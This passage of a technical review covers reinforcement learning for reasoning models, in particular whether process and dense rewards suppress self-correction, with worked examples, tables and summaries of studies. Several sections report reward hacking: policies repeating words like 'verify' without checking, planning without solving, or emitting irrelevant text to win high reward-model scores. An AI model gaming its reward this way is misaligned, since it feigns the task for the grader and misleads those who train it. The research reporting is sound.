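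How much a base model reflects may affect how much it can learn from reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), a small amount of fine-tuning introduced behaviours such as verification and backtracking to models that lacked them, and those models then gained much more from reinforcement learning. Backtracking and verification mattered most on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The researchers conclude that such behaviours are a cause of improvement, though Countdown is a favourable case because the natural way to solve it is to try combinations and reject those that fail.

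### How much self-correction adds to accuracy

Frequent reflection does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero solutions per problem and compared those with reflection to those without. On nearly half of the problems, the solutions with reflection were no more accurate. This comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, because a model has more reason to reflect when an attempt is already going badly.

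Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, avoided this problem by comparing answers within the same solution. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer. The researchers treated everything up to the first candidate as forward reasoning and everything after it as reflection. Human reviewers checked 426 marked candidates and found that about 94% were marked accurately.

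More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. Most models turned a wrong answer into a right one in less than 2% of reflections. Averaged over the benchmarks, the final answer was only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first candidate, although reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens. The models also reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidate answers per solution on MATH500 but only 3.7 on the harder 2025 AIME.

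The average gain looks small partly because most first answers were already right. The share of first-answer errors that reflection removed, after subtracting any new errors, varies a lot between benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
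| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, MATH500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, Olympiad Bench | 78.4% | 82.6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |

The MATH500 figures may overstate self-correction, because if the marking model picks out the wrong number as a first answer, a correct final answer will look like a repair. Misreading about 6% of candidates could explain much of the apparent gain, because only 5 to 8% of first answers on this benchmark were wrong. The AIME figures are less exposed to this error, and they show little repair after the first answer on hard problems.

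Reflection after the first answer does have some value. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at its first candidate answer, average length fell by 30% and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

A more basic limit is that the study's method can't detect repairs made before the first candidate answer. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before its first candidate and 3,705 after it, so more than three quarters of the text counted as forward reasoning. In the invented solution above, the method would count the correction from 52 to 46, but it would miss a correction made before the addition, such as changing the number of multiples of 5 from 20 to 19.

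The same limit applies to what Kang and colleagues found about reinforcement learning when they compared two models before and after it. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points in first-answer accuracy and 0.1 points from later reflection, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3 points. The improvement in first answers could mean that the models made fewer mistakes, or that they corrected more of them before giving an answer.

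Kang and colleagues also tried to teach self-correction by fine-tuning two models on examples. They built five datasets from the same 6,000 problems, all with correct final answers. The share of examples that corrected a wrong answer before reaching the right one ranged from none to all. Changing this share had no consistent effect. The chance that a wrong candidate answer would be followed by a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%, and accuracy varied by no more than 1.7 points.

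In another experiment, they cut off each training example after a set number of candidate answers, from one to six, while keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on the longest reflections were 4.05 points more accurate on average than those trained on the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain. They suggest that text written after an answer exposes the model to other ways of solving the problem, so reflection that confirms an answer may be useful for training even if it rarely changes that answer.

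### Can later attempts make an answer worse?

A less favourable account of later attempts comes from Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, whose title stands for "forest of errors". They compared the first complete solution in a chain of reasoning with the alternatives that followed it. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, setting aside cases in which both were right, the outcomes were:

- right at first, then wrong: 15.5%
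- wrong at first, still wrong: 79.1%
- wrong at first, then right: 5.4%

These are shares of the remaining cases, but the paper also presents the middle figure as the chance that a wrong first solution stays wrong. The actual chance is 79.1 / (79.1 + 5.4), or 94%. Across five models and two benchmarks (the other was GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions), later attempts corrected 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions.

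Both studies therefore find that late repair is rare on hard problems, but they disagree on whether continuing helps overall. Kang and colleagues measured a gain of 2.9 points for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME. Jiang and colleagues report a final accuracy of 61.1% for the same model and competition. Together with their three percentages, this implies that the model's first solutions were right about 65% of the time, so later attempts lowered its accuracy by about 4 points. Kang and colleagues divide the text by candidate answers, while Jiang and colleagues divide it by complete solutions, which may explain part of the conflict. Kang and colleagues also sampled each AIME problem 32 times, while the 61.1% is an average of only three runs.

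"Forest" refers to how errors spread. Jiang and colleagues used language models to find errors and link each one to the earlier error that probably caused it, which produced a set of trees. Correcting the error at the root of a tree slowed how quickly new errors appeared, even when the correction came late. This didn't happen when only errors further down were corrected, because the root error kept producing more.

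On the 2025 AIME, the first solutions from Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, or about 49 errors in total. An accuracy of around 60% is hard to reconcile with that many errors unless most of them are harmless or soon repaired. The language models may also be marking too many steps as errors.

The researchers then tested repair by inserting a prompt that pointed out an error made early in the reasoning. During its first solution, Qwen3-8B made a real correction 67% of the time. In 32% of cases it made a fake correction, which changes the wording but keeps the faulty logic. During later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64% and refusals to 31%, while real corrections fell to about 5%. Testing for repair only in later attempts may therefore miss most of a model's ability to do it.

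### When revision helps

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) explains mathematically why it matters which error a model finds. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps, each with a right and a wrong option, and the policy chooses the right one half the time. A single attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Ruling out one complete failed attempt removes only about one path in a million, but recognizing that the first step was wrong removes half of all paths.

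Their model of search treats each reflection as marking one step as wrong, which lowers the probability of choosing that step again from the same point. If reflection finds only errors in the second half of an n-step solution until it has eliminated all of them, the chance of a correct first step does not improve for 2^(n/2) attempts, or 1,024 attempts for 20 steps. If reflection finds the earliest error, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps and the number of options at each step, while independent sampling can need exponentially many. The growth stays polynomial even if reflection sometimes misses the earliest error, as long as its chance of finding that error stays above some minimum once the same error has occurred repeatedly.

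This result depends on strong assumptions, including that the model never resumes from a step it has already rejected. A model that keeps making fake corrections would violate this assumption. The argument is consistent with what Jiang and colleagues observed about root errors. It also explains how reflection can be very valuable in principle but add little in practice, since rechecking a finished answer rarely leads back to the step where the reasoning first went wrong.

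Wolf and colleagues also examined real reasoning models on the 2025 AIME. At successive points in a solution, they estimated the prefix value, which is the probability that the policy reaches the correct answer from there. Self-corrections sometimes lowered this value and sometimes raised it sharply. An average over all reflections can therefore hide a few that rescue a solution.

*Reasoning with Exploration* offers evidence that training that increases reflection can also increase accuracy. Policies trained with its bonus for uncertain tokens produced longer solutions and more reflective sentences, identified by words such as "verify" or "check", without a higher rate of repetition. With PPO on Qwen2.5-7B, the bonus raised pass@1 on the 2025 AIME from 7.9% to 11.7% and pass@256 from 43.3% to 56.7%. With GRPO, pass@1 rose only from 10.7% to 11.8%.

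The bonus applied to uncertain tokens of every kind, so the experiment doesn't show that reflection caused the gains. It does show how the two kinds of exploration can interact. In these runs, reflective sentences became more frequent while entropy fell at the points where they begin, because the policy had become more confident in producing them. A general loss of entropy might still make them rarer, since they tend to begin where the policy is unsure.

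Checks can also be worthless. In one example, the model trained without the bonus proposed the list 1, 9, 9, 9 and 7, stated that the sum was 30 as required, when it is 35, and declared the check correct. The paper also describes an earlier attempt to directly reward words such as "wait" and "verify". The policy learned to repeat the words without doing any of the reasoning that normally accompanies them.

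### Measuring repair instead of reflective words

If most reflection only confirms an answer, the drop in reflective language is a poor measure of whether a model can still correct its errors. Suppose that 95 of every 100 reflections confirm a result and five correct a mistake. If training removes 50 of the confirming reflections, the amount of reflection falls by half, but the model still makes all five corrections. If training instead removes only the five corrections, reflection falls by just 5%, even though the model no longer corrects any mistakes.

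To find out whether dense rewards suppress self-correction, a study has to directly measure how well the policy repairs errors. One way is to insert a known error into a partial solution, as *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* did, and have the policy continue the solution, both before and after training. The test should include errors from the policy's own failed attempts, which it may find harder to recognize. Errors should appear both before and after the first candidate answer. The correctness of the final answer is a safer measure of success than a process reward model's score, because the model may misjudge a repaired solution.

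The number of corrections can also be misleading, because a better policy has fewer mistakes to correct. Suppose a policy makes 40 serious mistakes in 100 problems and corrects 20 of them. After training, it makes 10 and corrects 6. The number of corrections has fallen by 70%, but the share of mistakes corrected has risen from 50% to 60%.

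## What a dense reward pays for

Whether a dense reward discourages self-correction depends on what it measures and how researchers convert it into advantages. Some dense rewards score whether a step is correct, others whether the model has made any mistake so far, and others how much the step changes the chance of success. The conversion can determine whether training makes a mistaken step more or less probable.

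### One solution, three sets of scores

Suppose a problem asks for the average speed of a car that travels 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. The table below shows an invented solution with invented prefix values. The values start at 0.4, which means the policy solves the problem 40% of the time.

| Step | Text of the solution | Prefix value after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole trip is 120 km. | 0.6 |
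| 2 | The average of 30 and 60 is 45, so the car averages 45 km/h. | 0.2 |
| 3 | At 45 km/h, the trip takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. | 0.1 |
| 4 | But the outward leg takes 2 hours and the return 1 hour, so 45 is wrong. | 0.5 |
| 5 | Divide the total distance by the total time instead. | 0.8 |
| 6 | 120 km in 3 hours is 40 km/h. | 1.0 |

Step 2 is a wrong turn and step 3 builds on it. Step 4 spots the error, and the last two steps repair it. Three scoring rules treat this sequence very differently:

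| Score | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First-error rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in prefix value | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Scoring each step for correctness gives the repair the same reward as any other correct step. Step 3 still requires some judgement, because its division is right but uses the wrong speed. The first-error rule marks the first mistake and every step after it as wrong. This helps find where a proof fails, but it gives the repair the same score as the mistake.

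The change in prefix value gives step 4 the highest score, because noticing the error raises the chance of success from 10% to 50%. This scoring method also takes the most computation if researchers estimate each prefix value by restarting the policy many times.

### From scores to advantages

The simplest way to use these scores is to credit each step with its own score. If the score is the change in prefix value, the wrong turn gets −0.4, even though the solution succeeds.

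Reinforcement learning more often credits an action with its own reward plus all later ones, because an action can have delayed effects. The process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* does this. When the rewards are changes in prefix value, the intermediate values in the sum cancel, leaving the final value minus the value just before the step. For the wrong turn, this is 1.0 − 0.6, or +0.4.

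| Credit before subtracting a baseline | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step's own change | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Sum of changes from the step to the end | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Every step now gets positive credit, and the wrong turn gets twice as much as the correct final step. The same scores can therefore raise or lower the probability of a wrong turn, depending on how the training program adds them.

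But over many solutions, the two rules give the same average credit. After the wrong turn the prefix value is 0.2, so one continuation in five succeeds. With summed changes, the wrong turn gets 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 when the continuation succeeds and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 when it fails. The average is −0.4, which is the step's own change (0.2 − 0.6). Crediting each step with its own change removes the noise from what happens later, but if the prefix values are accurate, it doesn't make a wrong turn any less probable in the long run than training on outcomes would.

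The baseline can break this agreement. Suppose the program subtracts the average of the six sums, 0.57, from each sum. The wrong turn then gets −0.17, but the correct final step gets −0.37. The final step scores lower because success was already likely when it began, so little reward remained.

### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding changes in prefix value is a case of a much older method. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best policy. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

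F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the potential is the prefix value, F is the change in prefix value.

The guarantee holds because the extra rewards telescope. With γ = 1, they add up over a solution to the final potential minus the initial one. All solutions to a problem start from the same state, so if they also end at the same potential, they get the same total extra reward, which can't change which solution is best. Prefix values end at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so their total equals the outcome reward minus a constant, which also preserves the ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an extra reward of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some tasks.

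Suppose a designer rewards only self-correction, by rewarding every rise in prefix value and ignoring the falls. The six-step solution receives 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1, while a solution that climbs from 0.4 to 1.0 without a mistake receives only 0.6. The policy can therefore get more reward by making mistakes and repairing them. Penalizing the falls removes this incentive, which helps make it safe to reward repairs.

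The guarantee covers only the optimal policy. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that learners with and without shaping reach the same optimal policy but behave differently during training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep an estimated value for each action, shaping produces the same updates as starting from different estimates.

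Shaping may not improve exploration either. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) studies learners that explore by occasionally taking a random action. Its analysis suggests that potential-based shaping does not change how efficiently they explore, and it attributes the gains in practice to starting estimates that are too high or too low.

A language model learns only from the solutions it samples, over a limited number of updates. During that time, a shaped reward can make an approach so rare that the policy stops sampling it, even if the optimal policy would use it. The classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, as Bahrpeyma (2026) emphasizes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. But prefix values change as the policy learns.

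### PURE: the minimum instead of the sum

Correctness scores don't cancel when summed. In the example, the sums are 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the wrong turn gets three times as much credit as the final step. A policy can also raise its total by adding easy correct steps, which can't raise a telescoping sum.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that summing such scores ruined training. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a collection of steps that people had marked for correctness, and used it to train three Qwen models. In one nine-step solution, the first three steps only planned the work and the other six carried it out, with some errors. With summed rewards, the first planning step had an advantage of +2.54. All six solving steps had negative advantages, including one that the reward model had scored at 0.90, so a policy trained this way learns to plan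 without solving anything.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get 0. The program uses a smooth approximation of this rule. PURE normally works with correctness scores, but applying its rule to the changes in prefix value gives the six steps −0.4, −0.4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The correct first step gets the same reward as the wrong turn, and the repair gets 0 before the baseline is subtracted. The total process reward therefore depends only on the worst step, even if a later step fixes it. An added outcome reward would still distinguish the repaired solution from a failed one.

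With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, well below the untrained model's 39.5%. The minimum kept training stable for much longer, but a policy trained on process rewards alone still began to exploit the reward model at step 270. Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking:

- The policy planned without solving the problem, because planning steps had high scores.
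- It wrote the whole solution as one enormous step, because one choice of baseline penalized solutions with more steps.
- It produced an empty or irrelevant response, such as "Happy Birthday", because the reward model reads from left to right and scored the text without knowing that nothing would follow.

Giving the program the correct answers to a tenth of the problems prevented the late failure. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination averaged 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for outcome rewards alone. One benchmark, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 of those 5.0 points, with accuracy rising from 60.0% to 82.5%. The other two models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points, so a benefit is plausible but probably smaller than 5.0 points.

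### Progress measured with another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that process rewards should measure progress, meaning how much each step changes the chance of success, rather than correctness. Their reason is that a policy may need trivial or even incorrect steps to find an answer.

Measuring progress with the policy's own prefix values would add nothing to an outcome reward except a larger update, because the two have the same average effect. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a separate policy, called a prover, to complete the solution from each step. The credit for a step is

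Q(policy) + α · A(prover)

where Q(policy) is the trained policy's own chance of success after the step, A(prover) is the change in the prover's chance of success, and α sets the weight of the second term.

The choice of prover determines how much a wrong turn costs. One option is a prover that makes K attempts with the original policy and keeps the best. If the selection is perfect, this prover's chance of success from any point is the original policy's pass@K from there. In the six-step solution, that gives these changes:

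| Prover | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Best of 4 | +0.10 | −0.38 | −0.25 | +0.59 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Best of 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.03 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With four attempts, the reward for spotting the error rises to +0.59. With 32, the prover almost always finds the answer, even after the mistake, so the reward is nearly the same for every step. If the prover never recovered from a mistake, repairs would earn no credit, much as under the first-error rule.

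Setlur and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their theoretical analysis. A prover helps most when its chance of success varies a lot between the steps that the policy might take, and when it doesn't rank those steps too differently from the policy. In searches with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. A weak prover can also help a stronger policy. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice for both the 2-billion-parameter policy and the 9-billion-parameter one.

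For both policies, the combined reward gave over 7% higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone. The smaller policy reached the same accuracy about six times faster. When the reward was a strong prover's chance of success, rather than the change in that chance, the policy learned only to rephrase the question, since the prover could still solve the problem from there.

### PRIME: rewards without step labels

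PRIME derives a reward for every token from final answers alone. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls this an implicit process reward model, whereas an explicit one learns from labelled steps.

In PRIME, which Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, a second language model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones while the policy trains. It does so by assigning correct solutions a higher probability than a reference model does, and incorrect solutions a lower one. The reward for a token is

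r = β · ln(π₂ / π_ref)

where π₂ and π_ref are the probabilities that the second model and the reference model give the token, and β is a scaling constant. If β is 0.05 and the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the reward is about +0.02. If they are the other way round, it is −0.02.

The token rewards add up to the second model's score for the whole solution. At any point, the total so far is a kind of average of the scores of all the ways the reference model might continue. This total is a learned estimate similar to the prefix value, and each token's reward is the amount by which the token changes it. The words that begin a repair get a positive reward if the second model has learned that solutions containing them tend to succeed.

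PRIME then sums the token rewards from each token onward and adds the outcome reward, using the average reward of the group's other solutions as the baseline (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). A wrong turn in a successful solution can therefore still get positive credit, as in the telescoping example.

Step labels may not add much to this method. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which supplied the idea behind PRIME, found no further improvement from also training on step labels. PRIME improved average results by 15.1% over the fine-tuned model it started from. That gain includes the effect of the outcome reward, so it doesn't show how much the token rewards contributed.

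### PACR: the assumption of rising confidence

*PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the policy's confidence in the correct answer should generally rise during a good solution. After each step, the method appends a phrase that introduces the final answer and measures the log-probability of the correct answer. The step's gain is the change in this log-probability. Confidence differs from prefix value because the policy has to answer without further reasoning. A sound plan can therefore raise the prefix value without raising confidence.

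The assumption has some empirical support. In tests with several open models, correct solutions had a larger share of steps with positive gains than incorrect solutions did. Among correct solutions, those that GPT-5 judged logically coherent had a larger share of these steps than those that reached the answer through flawed reasoning.

Yoon and colleagues also prove that the average gain is never negative for steps sampled by a version of the policy conditioned on the answer. For steps the policy samples normally, the same formula implies an average gain of zero or less. Suppose confidence is 0.4 and the next step is equally likely to raise it to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2. The average confidence is still 0.4, but the average log-probability falls by 0.14. The proof therefore doesn't show that confidence should rise steadily in every sound solution, and it may well not do so when a solution includes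 a repaired mistake.

Sparse-PACR, one of two versions of PACR, adds a reward for the share of steps that raise confidence. If confidence followed the prefix values in the example, the six-step solution would score 4/6, while a correct solution without a wrong turn could score 1. This version therefore favors direct solutions over repaired ones, even when both are correct.

Dense-PACR sums the gains from each step onward. It then rescales the sums across solutions at the same step number, so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This part of the advantage is never negative, so only the outcome reward can directly penalize a step. A step with a score of 0 can still become less probable, because raising the probability of alternatives lowers its own.

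When the researchers instead subtracted the average of the other solutions, which gives below-average steps negative advantages, accuracy rose faster at first but levelled off early and ended lower than with rescaling. They conclude that penalizing intermediate steps cuts exploration short. The comparison supports that conclusion, but rescaling also changes the size of the advantages, which could account for some of the difference.

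On three models, Dense-PACR's average score was 2.5 to 3.0 points higher than that of an outcome-only baseline. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2.7 of the 3.0 points came from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME.

### Cliff: stopping at the first mistake

The method in *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) might appear to apply the first-error rule. A stronger language model, the teacher, reads the policy's solutions and finds the first mistake in each one that fails. The researchers reason that later steps are hardly worth evaluating because they depend on a false step. That reasoning doesn't hold for a correction, which rejects the false step instead of building on it.

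In practice, Cliff makes an exception for corrections. It splits only failed solutions, and its instructions tell the teacher never to flag "a failed attempt corrected later". The six-step solution should therefore get the same positive advantage throughout, including for its wrong turn. The advantages are:

| Part of the group | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Correct solution | A(correct) − b |
| Failed solution, before the first mistake | λ · A(correct) − b |
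| Failed solution, from the first mistake on | A(incorrect) − b |

A(correct) and A(incorrect) are the usual GRPO advantages, and b makes the average over all tokens zero. Suppose all the solutions in a group have the same length, half are correct, and each failed one goes wrong halfway through. With λ = 0, b is 0.25, and the three rows become +0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. The valid part of a failed solution still gets a slightly negative advantage, although the paper's abstract describes it as positive.

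Cliff gives no reward for valid beginnings (λ = 0) because that reward encourages padding. Raising λ to 1 increased average length from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 64.0%. Plain GRPO reached 61.7%. Using the same teacher only to judge whether whole solutions were correct gave 62.4%, so most of Cliff's gain over GRPO seems to come from locating the mistake.

Cliff's treatment of self-correction depends on the teacher following its instructions. Han and colleagues compared where teachers and people located the first mistake in 50 failed solutions. Given a correct reference solution, the strongest teacher came within one sentence of the human choice 80% of the time, and Qwen3-32B did so 57%. The test didn't examine repaired mistakes separately. If a teacher wrongly flags a repaired mistake in a solution that later fails for another reason, Cliff penalizes everything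 after that point, including the repair.

### Step-level rewards inside GRPO

Even GRPO with a plain outcome reward distinguishes between steps when solutions begin with the same text. Suppose four of the ten solutions in a group are correct. Five share their text up to and including the wrong turn, and only one of these recovers. The shared tokens get +1.22 from the successful solution and −0.82 from each of the four failures, or −0.41 on average. This average is what they would get if GRPO gave the shared text a reward of 0.2, the success rate of the five solutions that contain it. That success rate is also an estimate of the prefix value.

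*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that this equivalence is exact for any group, as long as every token has equal weight in the update and the policy is updated once per batch. The reward for each shared stretch of text is in effect the average outcome of the solutions that contain it.

They also checked how often solutions overlap in practice. When they trained a small model with groups of six solutions, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained a shared opening. A single shared token counts as an overlap, so this figure is weak evidence of how much step-level credit GRPO provides. The overlapping share grew sharply during training, but two solutions that make the same mistake in different words still share no credit for it.

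This hidden reward can work against a good solution. In one example by Sullivan and Koller, six solutions have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. Their average is 0.33, compared with 0.42 for the whole group. GRPO therefore lowers the probability of the opening, although it leads to the best solution. Because three solutions contain the opening, it also counts three times in the update. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's weight by the number of solutions that share it. (This λ is unrelated to the one in Cliff.)

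To test whether the effect hinders exploration, they trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to choose left or right four times. One of the 16 possible paths earned a reward of 1. Paths that shared its first one or two moves but then diverged earned a negative reward, and all others earned 0.7. The table shows how often the models chose the best path in the last 50 of 250 training steps, averaged over five runs:

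| Moves shared with the best path | Reward for paths that then diverge | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 40% | 57% |
| 1 | −1.0 | 0% | 75% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 20% | 43% |
| 2 | −1.0 | 5% | 36% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0% | 38% |

In the second row, models trained with GRPO found the best path early in training but then abandoned it. Eight of the 16 paths start with the correct first move. If the model chose the remaining moves at random, these paths would average −0.75, compared with 0.7 for the other eight. A model that can't yet choose the later moves well therefore scores higher by avoiding that first move, but avoiding it also prevents the model from learning the later ones. Zhou and Li described this pressure on below-average openings. It can arise without a separate process reward, so an outcome reward can also lead a policy to abandon a promising approach before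 learning to complete it.

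## Do dense rewards suppress self-correction? The argument premise by premise

The argument that dense rewards suppress self-correction has four premises:

1. Models that score reasoning steps give low marks to wrong turns, and often to the repairs that follow them.
2. Training converts those marks into lower advantages for the tokens in those steps.
3. The policy then tries fewer alternatives and corrects fewer of its mistakes.
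4. Hard problems often take several attempts, so accuracy on them falls.

There is good evidence that some scorers misjudge repaired solutions, but very little evidence that training with such scorers makes a policy worse at repairing its mistakes.

### How step scorers treat repaired mistakes

Process reward models get little chance to learn what self-correction looks like from their usual training data. As Yang, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond the First Error*, they typically learn from every step of correct solutions, but from failed solutions only up to the first mistake. This made sense when language models rarely recovered from an error. Reasoning models do recover, so process reward models now have to judge text unlike their training data.

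To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions that all reached the correct answer. In one set every step was correct. In the other, the solutions contained mistakes that the model later repaired. Three open scorers then judged whether each solution was correct:

| Scorer | Accuracy, no mistakes | Accuracy, repaired mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
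| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Math-Shepherd rejected 73% of the repaired solutions, compared with 21% of those without mistakes. These rates are for whole solutions, so they don't show which steps received low scores. A low score for the mistake itself would be correct, but the case for suppression is stronger if the repair also receives a low score.

The test also can't detect a scorer that is too lenient, because one that accepted everything would be right every time. Leniency probably explains part of the Qwen scorer's good result. Yang and colleagues ran a second test on 800 solutions, with individual steps labeled by the o1 model and human annotators. The Qwen scorer accepted 97% of the correct steps, but 37% of the steps it accepted were wrong. Math-Shepherd and Skywork accepted only 38% and 35% of the correct steps. A policy trained with the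 Qwen scorer would often get high scores for wrong steps. One trained with Math-Shepherd would get low scores for most of its correct steps, whether or not they fixed an earlier mistake.

Yang and colleagues propose two rules for labelling the steps after a mistake:

- **Error propagation:** a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach.
- **Error cessation:** a step is correct if it repairs the earlier mistake or starts a new approach that contains no error.

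In the average-speed example, these rules reject only the mistaken average and the step that builds on it.

They had a language model apply the rules, then trained a new scorer on 1.7 million labelled examples. Human reviewers approved 96% of o1's labels but only 67% of GPT-4o's. The new scorer accepted 81% of correct steps, and 15% of the steps it accepted were wrong. When it chose among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 77.8% for the best other scorer.

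Only a small part of that gain seems to come from labelling what happens after the first mistake. In a separate comparison on the same solutions, a scorer with those labels reached 79.2% on MATH500 and solved 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. A scorer without them reached 78.0% and solved 6. With extra solutions to make up for the missing labels, the second scorer also reached 79.2% on MATH500 but solved only 5 AIME problems. Yang and colleagues used their scorers to select solutions and guide search, not to train a policy.

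*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the older convention, defining any continuation of a mistaken partial solution as mistaken. Its scorer learns from final answers alone, on the assumption that a failed solution contains at least one mistake and a successful one contains none. A solution that corrects an early mistake contradicts this assumption, because the definition makes the whole solution wrong while the correct final answer labels every part of it right. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis and suggest a conceptual extension for it.

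### When a repair makes a mistake look correct

Automatic labels often have the opposite fault. A common method accepts a step if at least one of several continuations from it reaches the right answer. If the step is wrong but each continuation repairs it with probability r, then with K continuations the mistake passes as correct with probability

1 − (1 − r)^K

With eight continuations, this is 34% when r is 5% and 83% when r is 20%. The better the model is at correcting itself, the fewer of its mistakes get a low label. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. When Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with two different models, the labels matched on only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions.

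Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. Another language model acts as a judge and reads each continuation that reaches the right answer. If a later step explicitly corrects the step under review, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. For example, if two of eight continuations succeed, both by revising the step, its label changes from correct under the original method to wrong under the new one.

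In one of their examples, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A scorer trained on the original labels gave this step 89 out of 100, and one trained on the corrected labels gave it 43.

Relabelling raised agreement with human labels from 61–67% to 67–71% across the seven models that wrote continuations, so about three labels in ten still differed from the human ones. On a benchmark for finding mistakes, the scorer's average F1, a combined measure of accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, rose from 30.4 to 44.3. It reached 57.4 after a further stage of training that adjusts labels that strongly conflict with the scorer's predictions.

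The benefit for choosing solutions was smaller. When the scorers picked one of eight solutions, average accuracy rose from 71.5% with the original labels to 74.7% with relabelling and 75.9% with both stages. A simple majority vote among the same eight solutions scored 75.8%.

Relabelling should leave good repairs alone, because a step that fixes a mistake doesn't need fixing itself. It does make a scorer stricter about mistakes, which is an improvement if the score is meant to judge correctness, since the original label for a repairable mistake is then wrong. But if the score is meant to estimate the prefix value, the right quantity is the share of continuations that succeed, including those that succeed by repair. Xie and colleagues did not test their scorers in reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether stricter labels would help or harm a policy.

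### From low marks to lower advantages

A low mark doesn't always reduce the advantage of the tokens it applies to. In the average-speed example, crediting each step with everything that follows turns the wrong turn's −0.4 into +0.4. Converting marks into advantages can also penalize correct steps, as when PURE's minimum rule gives a correct opening the same credit as the mistake after it.

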